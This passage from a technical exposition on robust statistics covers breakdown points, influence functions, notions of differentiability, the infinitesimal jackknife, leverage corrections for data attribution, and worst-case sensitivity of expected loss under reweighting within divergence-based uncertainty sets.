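Hampel's thesis also introduced the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because any positive fraction of bad data can move it any distance if the points lie far enough out. The median and Huber's estimator have a breakdown point of one half, the highest that a sensible estimator of location can achieve, because beyond that the bad data are the majority.

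The median shows how the local and global measures are related. The worst contamination puts all the bad data far out on one side. If P is standard normal, this moves the median by Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

| Fraction of bad data | Largest shift of the median | Approximation εγ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0127 | 0.0125 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.614 |

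The approximation is good at 1% and poor at 40%, and at 50% the true shift is infinite while εγ* is only 0.63. Hampel describes the curve of largest shifts as the bridge "between model and pole", where a pole is a point at which a function goes to infinity. The influence function gives the slope of the curve at the model, and the breakdown point gives the location of the pole. Nagy shows that if P is symmetric with a single peak, the median has the smallest possible worst-case shift among estimators that move by c when c is added to every data point.

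Neither γ* nor the breakdown point determines the other. Under a normal distribution, the normal scores estimator, which locates the centre of the data from their ranks, has the same influence function as the mean, so γ* is infinite for both. But the normal scores estimator has a breakdown point of 0.239, while the mean's is 0.

An estimator can also have a bounded influence function but a breakdown point of 0, which is more dangerous because the influence function looks reassuring. For data from a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails, the most efficient weighted average of the sorted data gives the value at quantile s a weight proportional to 6s(1 − s). Its influence function is bounded, with γ* = 3, so a fraction ε = 1% of bad data should move the estimate by at most about 0.03. But if that 1% lies at a distant value y, it occupies the top 1% of the ranks,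 which carry a total weight of 3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 0.0003. With y at one million, the estimate moves by about 298. The influence function misses this contribution because, for fixed y, it shrinks like ε² and so disappears from the derivative at ε = 0. The contribution still grows without limit in y for any fixed ε > 0, so the breakdown point is 0.

Similarly, in regression, Hampel and William Krasker designed an estimator to limit the influence of any single observation, but Davies proved in *Aspects of Robust Linear Regression* (1993) that its breakdown point is 0. He also showed that an estimator can have both high efficiency and a high breakdown point.

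A high breakdown point does not guarantee a good estimator. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 7 has an influence function of zero everywhere and never breaks down. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) argues that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among estimators that respond properly when the data shift or change scale, which excludes the constant estimator.

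### Heuristics used as theorems

The variance formula and the bound εγ* both rely on a linear approximation, which can fail even when the influence function exists. Nasser (2007), following Davies, objects in *Heuristics of Influence Function* that statisticians often treat these heuristics as theorems.

In one simple counterexample from Nasser, S(P) is the probability of the most probable single value. For a continuous distribution S is 0, and mixing in weight ε at any point raises it to ε, so the influence function equals 1 everywhere. It is bounded, and εγ* correctly gives the effect of contamination at one point. But its average over P is 1, not 0, and the expansion gives a value near 1 for a sample of n points, when the true value is 1/n. The derivative toward a point mass is 1, but the derivative toward another continuous distribution is 0, so averaging over points gives the wrong answer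 for a distribution spread over many of them.

Davies gave a more practical example, the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the data. He derived its influence function at the normal distribution and showed that both the bias bound and the variance formula fail. Adding one point to a large, evenly spaced normal sample has four times the effect that the influence function predicts. Croux proved in 1998 that, in random samples, the influence function fails to predict the effect of an added point even for the median. A new point moves the median by an amount that depends on the gap between the middle observations, and n times that gap stays random however large the sample size n becomes.

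Hampel and his coauthors had anticipated part of the objection. Their 1986 book, as quoted by Nasser, presents the influence function as "mainly a heuristic tool" and says that the variance formula gives the right answer "in all practical cases we know of". *Robust Regression and Outlier Detection* (Rousseeuw and Leroy, 1987) had argued that the shortest-interval midpoint has no influence function, because its error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). If so, the midpoint would not be a counterexample to the formula, but Davies's derivation contradicts the claim that it has no influence function. *Functional Delta Method* makes the more modest claim that, even where the expansion is hard to justify, it suggests what the limiting distribution should be, which a separate argument can then check.

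That defence works for the median, because direct proofs confirm its variance formula. A weaker form of the bias bound also holds. Huber showed that for statistics with a strong enough derivative, the largest shift is at most εγ* plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε, which is consistent with the median's shift of 0.140 at 10% contamination. Nasser lists trimmed means and several Huber-type estimators among the statistics smooth enough for such results. The mean lacks this strong derivative, but its expansion is still exact, so the smoothness conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

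## When the formulas are justified

A directional derivative gives the rate of change along one fixed path away from P. Statisticians also want it to apply to random samples, each of which departs from P in its own direction, and sometimes to all small changes at once. These uses require stronger forms of differentiability. Retraining adds further conditions because the fitted parameters depend on the data only through a minimization. Even when a derivative exists, showing that it predicts the effect of a change of realistic size requires a separate argument.

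### Gateaux, Hadamard and Fréchet derivatives

A statistic S is Gateaux differentiable at P if it has a derivative along every fixed direction. *Functional Delta Method* notes that the definition usually also requires the derivative to be linear and continuous in the direction. Linearity means that the derivative toward a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of the two derivatives. Gateaux differentiability is enough to predict the effect of a small change whose direction is known in advance, such as extra weight on a particular group.

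Hadamard differentiability allows the direction to change as ε shrinks, provided it converges. This difference from Gateaux differentiability matters even for functions of two variables. Let f(x, y) = x³y/(x⁴ + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0. At the origin, f has slope 0 along every straight line, so its Gateaux derivative is 0 in all directions. But on the parabola y = x², f equals x/2, so it increases at a rate of ½ as x increases. The parabola is tangent to the x-axis at the origin, and the derivative in that direction is 0, so f is not Hadamard differentiable there.

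The direction from P to the empirical distribution P_n changes with n, so a random sample approaches P along a path more like the parabola than the straight line. The linear approximation still holds if S has a Hadamard derivative. By the delta method, if √n(P_n − P) converges in distribution, then √n(S(P_n) − S(P)) converges in distribution to the derivative applied to the same limit. Hadamard derivatives also obey the chain rule, so an analyst can differentiate a complicated statistic in stages, for example from the data to the parameters and then from the parameters to a loss.

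Fréchet differentiability requires the linear approximation to hold for all small changes at once, with an error that shrinks faster than the size of the change. It supports bounds over a whole neighbourhood of P, but whether a statistic satisfies it depends on how one measures the size of a change, and many useful statistics do not. The mean, for example, fails when the distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their distribution functions. Moving a fraction ε of the probability to a point y changes the distribution by at most ε, but it can change the mean by about εy, which can be arbitrarily large. Nagy points out that if Q has no finite mean, then no mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ with ε > 0 has one either.

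Many common measures of financial risk are not even Hadamard differentiable. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2014), in *Quasi-Hadamard differentiability of general risk functionals and its application*, recover the delta method by allowing only directions with light enough tails and by measuring distance with extra weight on the tails. Their results cover the average of the worst outcomes, a standard risk measure, even when losses have no upper limit.

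The problem is simpler for a fixed dataset because only the n weights on the data points vary, and Hadamard and Fréchet differentiability are equivalent in finite dimensions.

### The premises of the retraining formula

The formula dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g_Q relies on the implicit function theorem. Let F(θ, ε) be the gradient of the expected loss on P_ε. Suppose that F(θ(P), 0) = 0, that F has continuous derivatives near (θ(P), 0), and that H, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to θ at that point, is invertible. Then for every small ε there is exactly one θ near θ(P) at which F(θ, ε) = 0, and this θ changes smoothly with ε. Differentiating F(θ, ε) = 0 with respect to ε gives the formula.

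The fit must therefore be a stationary point, the Hessian must be invertible, and the expected loss must be smooth. The best fit on P_ε must also stay close to the old one, because the theorem describes only the stationary point near θ(P). Computing H by averaging second derivatives at individual data points also assumes that the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. This is automatic for a finite dataset with smooth losses. For a continuous population, it is enough that the derivatives near θ(P) are bounded by a function of z with finite expectation.

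Some problems have no stationary point. If a straight line separates the two classes in a logistic regression, scaling up the parameters of that line always lowers the loss, so no finite θ minimizes it. A constraint can also put the minimum at a point where the gradient is not zero, as in Kopa and Dupačová's example.

### A flat minimum

Suppose the expected loss on P is θ⁴/4 and the loss on Q is −θ, so that Q pushes the parameter upward with unit force. The minimum on P is unique, at θ = 0, but the Hessian there is 0. The refitted parameter minimizes (1 − ε)θ⁴/4 − εθ, which gives

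θ(P_ε) = (ε/(1 − ε))^(1/3) ≈ ε^(1/3).

Giving Q a weight of ε = 10⁻⁶ moves the parameter by 0.01, which is 10,000 times ε. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the derivative is infinite.

The optimal value, unlike the minimizer, has a finite slope at ε = 0. It is about −¾ε^(4/3), so its slope there is 0, which matches the envelope formula L(θ(P), Q) − V(P). *Directional Behaviour of Optimal Solutions in Nonlinear Mathematical Programming* obtains the directional derivative of the optimal value from a Hölder property, which bounds the movement of the solutions by some power of the perturbation. The cube-root movement here satisfies such a bound.

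A penalty on large parameters restores the derivative, but predictions based on it may be accurate only for very small ε. Adding 0.005θ² to every loss raises the Hessian from 0 to 0.01, so the formula predicts a movement of 100ε. At ε = 0.0001 the prediction is 0.01 and the true movement is 0.0099. At ε = 0.001 the prediction is 0.1, but the parameter moves only 0.068 because the quartic term's gradient is no longer negligible. In general, for a penalty that gives a Hessian of λ, the formula is accurate only when ε is small compared with λ^(3/2). The same problem can arise in trained neural networks, whose losses often have many nearly flat directions.

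### Tied minima and Danskin's theorem

Let the loss be half the squared error, capped at ½ so that distant points stop affecting the fit. Suppose P puts half its probability at −3 and half at 3. Fitting θ = 3 gives a loss of 0 on half the data and ½ on the other half, so the expected loss is ¼, and fitting θ = −3 gives the same. Adding a small weight ε at 3 makes θ = 3 the best fit, while removing weight there (ε < 0) makes θ = −3 the best fit. The fitted parameter therefore jumps by 6 as ε passes through 0.

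Applying the retraining formula at θ = −3 would not reveal the problem. The Hessian there is ½, which is invertible, and the gradient of the capped loss at the distant point 3 is 0, so the predicted movement is 0. This is correct for the local minimum, which stays at −3 but is no longer the best fit.

The optimal value does not jump. With weight ε added at 3, or removed from it if ε is negative, the two candidate fits have expected losses of (1 − ε)/4 and (1 + ε)/4. The smaller of these is

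V(P_ε) = (1 − |ε|)/4,

which has slope −¼ on the right of 0 and ¼ on the left. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, gives such slopes in general. *First and Second-Order Directional Derivatives of a Max-Type Function* states it for a maximum, where the directional derivative is the largest derivative among the tied solutions. For a minimum it is the smallest, which gives Dupačová's rule that V initially changes at the smallest value of L(θ, Q) − V(P) among the tied fits.

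The theorem requires the derivative to be continuous and the parameters to lie in a closed, bounded set, so that a better solution cannot escape to infinity. In the example, the two tied fits give slopes of 0 − ¼ = −¼ and ½ − ¼ = ¼, and the smaller is correct. Krätschmer and colleagues prove a similar rule for risk measures defined as the largest of a family of simpler ones.

With ties, however, the derivative is no longer linear in the direction. Adding weight at 3 lowers the optimal value at a rate of ¼, and so does adding weight at −3, but adding equal weight at both reproduces P, so the value doesn't change. The influence function therefore averages −¼ over P instead of 0, and the usual normal approximation fails. In a random sample of n points, one cluster is almost always slightly larger than the other, and the fit goes to the larger one. This lowers the optimal value below ¼ by about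 |Z|/(4√n), where Z is a standard normal variable. The optimal value never exceeds ¼ and averages about 0.23 with 100 points.

### Losses with kinks

The median can have a derivative even though the absolute loss |θ − x| has a kink, as the normal example showed. For any continuous population whose density f is positive at the median m, the expected loss has second derivative 2f(m) at m, and the median moves toward a new point at the rate 1/(2f(m)).

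Exchanging the derivative and the average would give the wrong answer here. The second derivative of |θ − x| is 0 everywhere except at θ = x, where it does not exist, so a program that differentiates the loss twice at each data point and averages the results will return a Hessian of 0. *Functional Delta Method* avoids the problem by averaging the gradient first and then differentiating.

If the density at the median is zero, the derivative becomes infinite. Take the density |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, which is zero at its median, 0. Replacing a fraction ε of the distribution with contamination well above the median moves the median to √(ε/(1 − ε)), so 1% contamination moves it by about 0.1. If the distribution has a gap around the median, the median can jump across the gap.

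Other quantiles follow the same pattern. A new point above the quantile at level p raises it at the rate p/f, and a point below lowers it at the rate (1 − p)/f, where f is now the density at the quantile. At the 99th percentile of a standard normal distribution, f is 0.027, so these rates are about 37 and 0.4. If 1% of the data are bad and all of them are large, the linear formula predicts a rise of 0.37. But the bad points fill the whole top 1%, so the percentile can rise without limit as they get larger. The formula gives the correct derivative, but a 1% change in the data is far too large for the linear approximation.

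### The infinitesimal jackknife

Louis Jaeckel introduced a way of applying the linear formula to many changes of a finite dataset in 1972, and statisticians call it the infinitesimal jackknife. Give each data point a weight wᵢ, with every weight equal to 1 at the start. Deleting a point sets its weight to 0 and duplicating it sets the weight to 2. The fit θ(w) makes the weighted sum of gradients zero, and its linear approximation is

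θ(w) ≈ θ(P) − H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1) gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient at point i and H is the Hessian of the average loss. After one factorization of H, each new set of weights costs only a matrix-vector product. This makes it attractive for cross-validation, which refits a model many times with different points left out, and for the bootstrap, which refits it to random resamples of the data.

Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proved an error bound for a fixed dataset, without assuming that the points are a random sample. They let θ range over a closed, bounded set and make five assumptions:

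- Each gradient is continuously differentiable in θ.
- The Hessian of the average loss is invertible at every θ in the set, and its inverse never exceeds a constant C_op in size.
- The root mean square of the gradients over the data is bounded, and so is that of the individual Hessians.
- Near the original fit, the individual Hessians change at most in proportion to the distance moved, again in root mean square, with a constant L_h.
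- The root mean square of the weights is at most a constant C_w.

Bounding the root mean square of the gradients is much easier than bounding every gradient. When estimating the mean of normal data, the largest gradient in the sample grows without limit as n increases, but the average squared gradient converges to θ² + 1.

The accuracy then depends on what Giordano and colleagues call set complexity. Reweighting must change the average gradient by at most δ at every θ in the set, and the same must hold for the average Hessian. If δ is below a threshold set by the other constants, the error is at most

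2 C_op² (1 + D C_w L_h C_op) δ²,

where D is the number of parameters. Halving δ therefore cuts the bound to a quarter.

The outlier among the ten values shows where the square comes from. Removing it lowers the mean by 0.3, but the linear formula predicts a drop of 0.27. The difference of 0.03 is roughly the product of the change in the average gradient, 0.27, and the change in the Hessian, 0.1. Both changes are at most δ, so their product is at most δ². In models whose loss is not quadratic, the Hessian also changes as the parameters move, which adds an error of the same order.

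If the individual gradients and Hessians are bounded, removing any fixed number k of points gives a δ at most proportional to 1/n and an error at most proportional to 1/n². The removal typically changes the fit by an amount of order 1/n, so the relative error approaches zero as n grows. If only the root mean squares of the gradients and Hessians are bounded, the bound on the error weakens to order 1/n.

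The bound is useless if the weights can change too freely. If we put all the weight on the point with the largest gradient, the average gradient at the original fit changes by that point's full gradient, however large n is, and there is no reason to expect a linear formula to predict the result. Giordano and colleagues adapted a 1983 proof by Brenton Clarke that fitted parameters are Fréchet differentiable. Clarke wanted a derivative valid for every nearby distribution, which required bounded gradients. Giordano and colleagues consider only one dataset and a limited set of weights, which removes that requirement, so the formula can work for the mean even though the mean has no Fréchet derivative in Clarke's sense.

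In one experiment they grouped mouse genes by how their activity changed after an influenza infection, and used cross-validation to decide how smooth the fitted curves should be. The model had about 39,000 parameters. Finding the optimum took 42 seconds and computing the Hessian took about 360 seconds, after which the approximations were nearly instantaneous. Exact cross-validation took up to about ten times as long. The linear formula underestimated the exact cross-validation error, but the gap was no larger than the gap between the exact cross-validation error and the error on test data. The calculation was feasible only because most entries of the Hessian were zero. The formula also required careful optimization, because some common methods stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and the approximation did not work well there.

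More terms of the Taylor series can reduce the error. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, derive them one after another by repeatedly differentiating the condition that the weighted gradient is zero. If Δ is the linear estimate of the parameter change, the next term is

−½ H⁻¹ [T(Δ, Δ) + 2 (ΔH) Δ],

where ΔH is the direct effect of reweighting on the Hessian and T contains the third derivatives of the average loss. Every term uses the same inverse Hessian, and the error of the series depends on the size of the next derivative. For the outlier, T = 0, ΔH = −0.1 and Δ = −0.27, so the extra term is −0.027. The predicted fall in the mean goes from 0.27 to 0.297, and another term makes it 0.2997.

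### Curvature that changes slowly

Requiring a well-behaved Hessian at every θ is a serious restriction, even for logistic regression. Each data point's contribution to the curvature is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is its predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when the score θ′x is 0, but 0.000045 when the score is 10. If the allowed parameters include both cases, C_op may have to be more than 5,000 times as large as the curvature near the fit would require. Because the error bound contains the square of C_op, the bound is then almost uninformative, even if the fit stays far from the flat region.

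Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, avoid this by assuming that the loss is pseudo self-concordant. With one parameter this means

|ℓ′′′| ≤ R ℓ′′,

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to θ and R is a constant. Over a distance s, the second derivative can then change by a factor of at most exp(Rs). Curvature can still become tiny far away, but it cannot vanish suddenly, and within a short distance the Hessian stays within a factor of 2 of its original value. Logistic regression satisfies the condition with R equal to the greatest length of an input vector x.

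They use this property to compare the influence function calculated from n data points with the one for the whole population. For large enough n, the squared difference is with high probability at most of order

R² p⋆² / (μn),

apart from logarithmic factors, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian. They measure the difference relative to the Hessian, so that changing the units of a parameter does not change the error. The number p⋆ is an effective dimension, the trace of H⁻¹G, where G is the covariance matrix of the gradients. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, p⋆ is the actual number of parameters p. It can be much smaller or larger when the model is wrong, and p itself enters the bound only through a logarithm. A nearly flat direction still makes the bound large because it makes μ small.

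In simulations with nine parameters, the squared error fell at the rate 1/n, matching the bound. On two real datasets the rate differed, possibly because the researchers had to use the full dataset in place of the unknown population.

Fisher and colleagues also bound the error of the linear formula when a new point receives a finite weight ε. For small ε and large n, the error in the estimated rate of change is at most of order ε + √(p⋆/n), again ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The bound is loose for very small ε because the second term remains as ε goes to 0, while the true error vanishes by the definition of a derivative.

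### Leverage

The leverage correction is exact in least squares. Let the loss be ½(y − θ′x)², and let A = Σ xᵢxᵢ′ be the Hessian of the summed loss. A point with input x and residual r = y − θ′x has gradient −rx, so the linear formula predicts that removing it changes the parameters by −rA⁻¹x. The Hessian without the point is A − xx′. Define the point's leverage as h = x′A⁻¹x. Then

(A − xx′) A⁻¹x = x − hx = (1 − h)x,

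and therefore (A − xx′)⁻¹x = A⁻¹x/(1 − h). A Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss, so the true change is

−rA⁻¹x / (1 − h).

The leverage h lies between 0 and 1. If h = 1, only this point determines the parameters along some direction, so removing the point makes the fit non-unique.

For example, fit a line through the origin to four points at x = 1, y = 0 and one point at x = 2, y = 4. Here A = 8 and the slope is 8/8 = 1. The last point has leverage 4/8 = 0.5 and residual 2. The linear formula predicts that removing it lowers the slope by 2 × 2/8 = 0.5, but the remaining points all have y = 0, so the slope actually falls from 1 to 0. Adding more terms of the Taylor series changes the predicted decrease from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875 and so on, slowly approaching the true decrease of 1.

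The prediction of the point's own loss has a further error. Removing the point raises its loss from ½ × 2² = 2 to ½ × 4² = 8, an increase of 6, but the linear formula predicts an increase of only 2. Correcting the slope for leverage raises the prediction to 4. The remaining 2 comes from the curvature of the point's loss. Computing that loss directly at the corrected slope, instead of multiplying the change in slope by the loss's gradient, gives the full increase of 6.

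High-leverage points are easy to miss because they pull the fit toward themselves. The last point has a residual of 2 when the fit includes it and 4 when it does not. In general, including a point with leverage h in the fit multiplies its residual by 1 − h, so a leverage of 0.9 reduces the residual to a tenth of its size.

### Models with many parameters

In logistic regression the leverage is h = σ(1 − σ) x′A⁻¹x, where A is again the Hessian of the summed loss. The correction is not exact here, because the curvature also depends on the parameters, but the remaining error is often small, even when leverages are high. In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied models in which the number of parameters p grows in proportion to n, so leverages do not vanish in large samples. They proved that, up to a smaller error, the linear formula for the test loss gives 1 − h times the true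 effect of removing a point. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a smooth convex loss and a penalty that curves upward in every direction.

Their corrected estimate computes the test loss at the leverage-corrected parameters, as in the line example. They tested it on simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as data points. With a weak penalty, the average leverage was about 0.69, so the linear formula would typically recover less than a third of a point's effect. The linear formula still ranked the training points fairly well. Its rank correlation with the true effects (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, which means it put about 94% of pairs in the right order. The corrected estimate had a τ of at least 0.99. With a penalty 1,000 times stronger, the average leverage fell to about 0.05 and both methods ranked the points perfectly.

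Linear estimates often correlate well with the results of retraining even though they are too small. As a partial explanation, Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that if most points have similar leverage, the linear formula shrinks all the effects by about the same factor and preserves their order. If leverages differ, the order can change. When they classified images of cats and dogs, the relationship between predicted and actual effects depended on how the groups of points were chosen, and a larger predicted effect did not always mean a larger actual one.

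For least squares with normal inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins also analyze the error of summing the corrected estimates over a group, and compare their result with Giordano and colleagues' earlier bound. With n data points and p parameters, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the earlier bound covers the removal of up to n/p² points, while Rubinstein and Hopkins's covers up to n/√p. For a million data points and 100 parameters, these limits are 100 and 100,000 points.

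Adding up individual corrections still ignores how the removed points interact, so the analysis assumes that different points affect the fitted parameters in nearly unrelated directions. Duplicates violate this assumption. Suppose two identical points in a least-squares problem each have a leverage of 0.4. The actual effect of removing both is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the linear estimate, but the sum of the individual corrections gives only 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 times that estimate, a third of the actual effect.

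Removing many points at random causes a different problem, which *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* addresses by multiplying the estimate by a further factor, n/(n − k), where k is the number of points removed. For example, if we remove 100 of 1,000 values, the linear formula gives 90% of the true change in their mean. Correcting each point for its leverage of 0.001 raises this only to 90.1%. Multiplying the corrected estimate by 1,000/900 brings it to within about 0.1% of the true change.

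The paper also derives how the errors grow in logistic regression with normal inputs, when both k and p are small compared with √n. Without logarithms and constants, the average errors for random removals are at most:

| Estimate of the parameter change | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula | (k^(3/2) p^(1/2) + k^(1/2) p^(3/2)) / n² |
| Sum of individual leverage corrections | (kp + k^(3/2) p^(1/2)) / n² |
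| The same sum multiplied by n/(n − k) | kp / n² |
| Newton step for the whole group | kp / n² |

If p is 100 times k, the linear formula's error is about ten times the Newton step's, and the individual corrections remove most of the difference. If k is much larger than p, the extra factor is also needed. The rates change when someone chooses the most damaging points to remove. In tests on simulated data and on film reviews, the Newton step and the sum with the extra factor were much more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for larger random removals.

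Earlier bounds could not explain this advantage. They required the loss to curve upward everywhere, which analysts often guaranteed by adding a penalty of strength λ. The bounds then contained a factor of 1/λ³. The λ that gives the best predictions is typically of order p/n, and with that choice these bounds grow with the size of the dataset, while the true error shrinks.

The newer proof requires upward curvature only near the end of the Newton step. Suppose the gradient there, on the remaining data, has length at most a, and the loss curves upward by at least c in every direction within a distance r. Beyond a distance of a/c, the curvature outweighs the leftover gradient and the loss rises with distance. If a/c is less than r, the loss therefore has a minimum within a/c of the end of the Newton step. The leftover gradient is small when the Hessian changes little along the step. An analyst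 can check these conditions without retraining. The minimum is the retrained fit if the loss is convex, but for a nonconvex loss, such as a neural network's, it is only a local minimum, and training might end at a different one.

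## Worst-case sensitivity when data are reweighted

A directional derivative can be computed only for a specified change in the data distribution. An analyst who does not know how the data will change can instead look for the change of a given size that raises the expected loss the most. This problem is simplest when the model stays fixed and only the probabilities of existing data points change, because the expected loss is then exactly linear in those probabilities.

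Let ℓᵢ be the fixed model's loss at point i, and let m and Var be the mean and variance of these losses under the original probabilities pᵢ. An imaginary adversary replaces each pᵢ with qᵢ, which changes the expected loss by

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ℓᵢ.

Suppose the losses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, all equally likely, so that m = 4 and Var = 10. An unrestricted adversary would put all the probability on the last point and raise the expected loss to 10. The analyst therefore confines the adversary to an uncertainty set, the set of all distributions within a distance ε of P. The result depends heavily on how the analyst measures distance.

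### Measuring the size of a reweighting

A φ-divergence compares the new probabilities with the old ones through their ratios:

D(Q, P) = Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Common choices are:

- Kullback–Leibler divergence, with φ(s) = s log s − s + 1
- modified χ²-divergence, with φ(s) = ½(s − 1)²
- total variation, with φ(s) = |s − 1|, which makes D the sum of the absolute differences |qᵢ − pᵢ| (many textbooks use half this sum)

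If the adversary moves 0.05 of the probability from the loss of 1 to the loss of 10, the total variation is 0.1, the χ²-divergence is 0.0125 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.0126. Moving only 0.025 halves the total variation but reduces both divergences to about a quarter of these values.

As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P excludes. An adversary with a finite Kullback–Leibler budget can therefore reweight the existing data points, but cannot alter them or add new ones.

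Another approach is to cap the ratios qᵢ/pᵢ directly. With a cap of 1/(1 − α), the largest expected loss the adversary can reach is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, a standard measure of financial risk. It is the average of the worst 1 − α share of the losses. At the 60% level, the cap is 2.5, which is just enough to raise the probabilities of the two largest losses from 0.2 to 0.5 each. The example therefore has a CVaR of (4 + 10)/2 = 7.

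### Why the loss grows like a square root

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, study how quickly the worst case gets worse as the uncertainty set expands from P. Let W(ε) be the largest expected loss over the set of size ε. The worst-case sensitivity is

S = lim [W(ε) − m] / g(ε) as ε falls to 0,

where the growth rate g(ε) is a function chosen to make the limit finite and positive. For total variation, g(ε) = ε and S is an ordinary derivative. For a smooth φ, such as the first two in the list, g(ε) = √ε.

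To derive the smooth case, write qᵢ = pᵢ(1 + tᵢ). The relative changes tᵢ must average to zero under P, since the probabilities still add up to 1. If φ′(1) = 0 and φ″(1) > 0, then φ(1 + t) ≈ ½φ″(1)t² for small t, so the limit on the divergence becomes

Σ pᵢtᵢ² ≤ 2ε/φ″(1),

up to smaller terms. Because the tᵢ average to zero, subtracting m from every loss does not affect the change in expected loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

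Σ pᵢtᵢ(ℓᵢ − m) ≤ √(Σ pᵢtᵢ²) √Var ≤ √(2ε Var/φ″(1)).

The adversary reaches this bound by making tᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ − m:

qᵢ = pᵢ[1 + √(2ε/(φ″(1)Var)) (ℓᵢ − m)].

These probabilities are all positive when ε is small, so the bound is attainable and

S = √(2Var/φ″(1)).

(Gotoh, Kim and Lim print the worst-case probabilities without the factor φ″(1). This makes no difference for the Kullback–Leibler and modified χ² divergences, where it equals 1.)

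The square root arises because a small reweighting changes the loss in proportion to its size but increases the divergence in proportion to the square of its size. Reducing the radius to a hundredth therefore reduces the worst-case increase in expected loss to a tenth. In the example, the Kullback–Leibler sensitivity is √20 ≈ 4.47, so a radius of 0.01 adds about 0.447 to the expected loss and a radius of 0.0001 adds about 0.045. The ordinary derivative of W with respect to ε is infinite at zero, even though the loss has a finite derivative along every mixture path toward another weighting of the same points.

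For a fixed model, the influence function of the expected loss is ℓᵢ − m, so the Kullback–Leibler sensitivity is √2 times the root mean square of ℓᵢ − m. The worst reweighting within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 1/(2n) therefore raises the expected loss by √(Var/n), which is one standard error of the average loss over n data points. With 1,000 test points, the worst reweighting within a radius of 0.0005 raises the expected loss by one standard error.

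The Kullback–Leibler result is older than the name. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, had already derived it together with the next term:

W(ε) = m + √(2Var) √ε + [κ₃/(3Var)] ε + …,

where κ₃ is the average of (ℓᵢ − m)³. Lam shows that the exact worst-case probabilities are proportional to pᵢ exp(βℓᵢ), where β grows with the radius. The proof therefore requires E_P[exp(tℓ)] to be finite for small t, which always holds for a finite dataset but fails for populations with very heavy tails. In the example, κ₃ = 36 and the extra term is 1.2ε. At ε = 0.1, the square-root term alone gives a worst-case loss of 5.41, both terms give 5.53, and the exact value is 5.51. For the modified χ²-divergence, the square-root formula is exact until one of the probabilities reaches zero, which happens here at ε ≈ 0.56.

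Lam also covers costs that depend on several independent draws from the same distribution, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. The adversary changes the common distribution of all the draws, so the expected cost is no longer linear in the probabilities and the exact worst case is hard to compute. The leading term has the same form as before, except that the variance of the cost's influence function replaces Var.

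### Formulas for other uncertainty sets

Under total variation, the adversary's best strategy is to move probability from the smallest loss to the largest. A budget of ε allows the adversary to move ε/2, because the sum includes both the decrease and the increase. The expected loss therefore rises by ε(max − min)/2, or 4.5ε in the example.

Suppose instead that no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1 + ε. Gotoh, Kim and Lim call the set of distributions this allows a budgeted uncertainty set. The adversary raises every probability by the full factor except that of the smallest loss, which it lowers to keep the total at 1. The sensitivity is m − min, or 3 in the example. With ε = 0.1, the four larger losses each get probability 0.22, the smallest gets 0.12, and the expected loss is 4.3. This is the same as discarding the best 9% of outcomes and averaging the rest, which is why the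 formula depends on the smallest loss rather than the largest.

The adversary may also mix P with another distribution Q, giving Q weight ε and P weight 1 − ε. If Q's probabilities can be at most pᵢ/(1 − α), the worst Q has expected loss CVaR_α, so the sensitivity is CVaR_α − m. The worst-case loss is exactly linear in ε up to ε = 1. If Q can be any distribution on the existing points, the worst Q puts all its probability on the point with the largest loss, and the sensitivity is max − m.

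The table gives these formulas and their values for three models, each with five equally likely losses. Model A has the losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, model B has 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and model C has 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5.

| Uncertainty set | Growth rate | Sensitivity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth φ-divergence (values for Kullback–Leibler) | √ε | √(2Var/φ″(1)) | 4.47 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| Total variation, as a sum of absolute differences | ε | (max − min)/2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
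| Ratios capped at 1 + ε | ε | m − min | 3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Mixture with the worst 40% | ε | CVaR₆₀% − m | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mixture with the single worst point | ε | max − m | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Numbers in different rows are not comparable. Model A has almost the same sensitivity in the first two rows, but at ε = 0.01 the Kullback–Leibler adversary adds about 0.46 to its loss, while the total-variation adversary adds 0.045.

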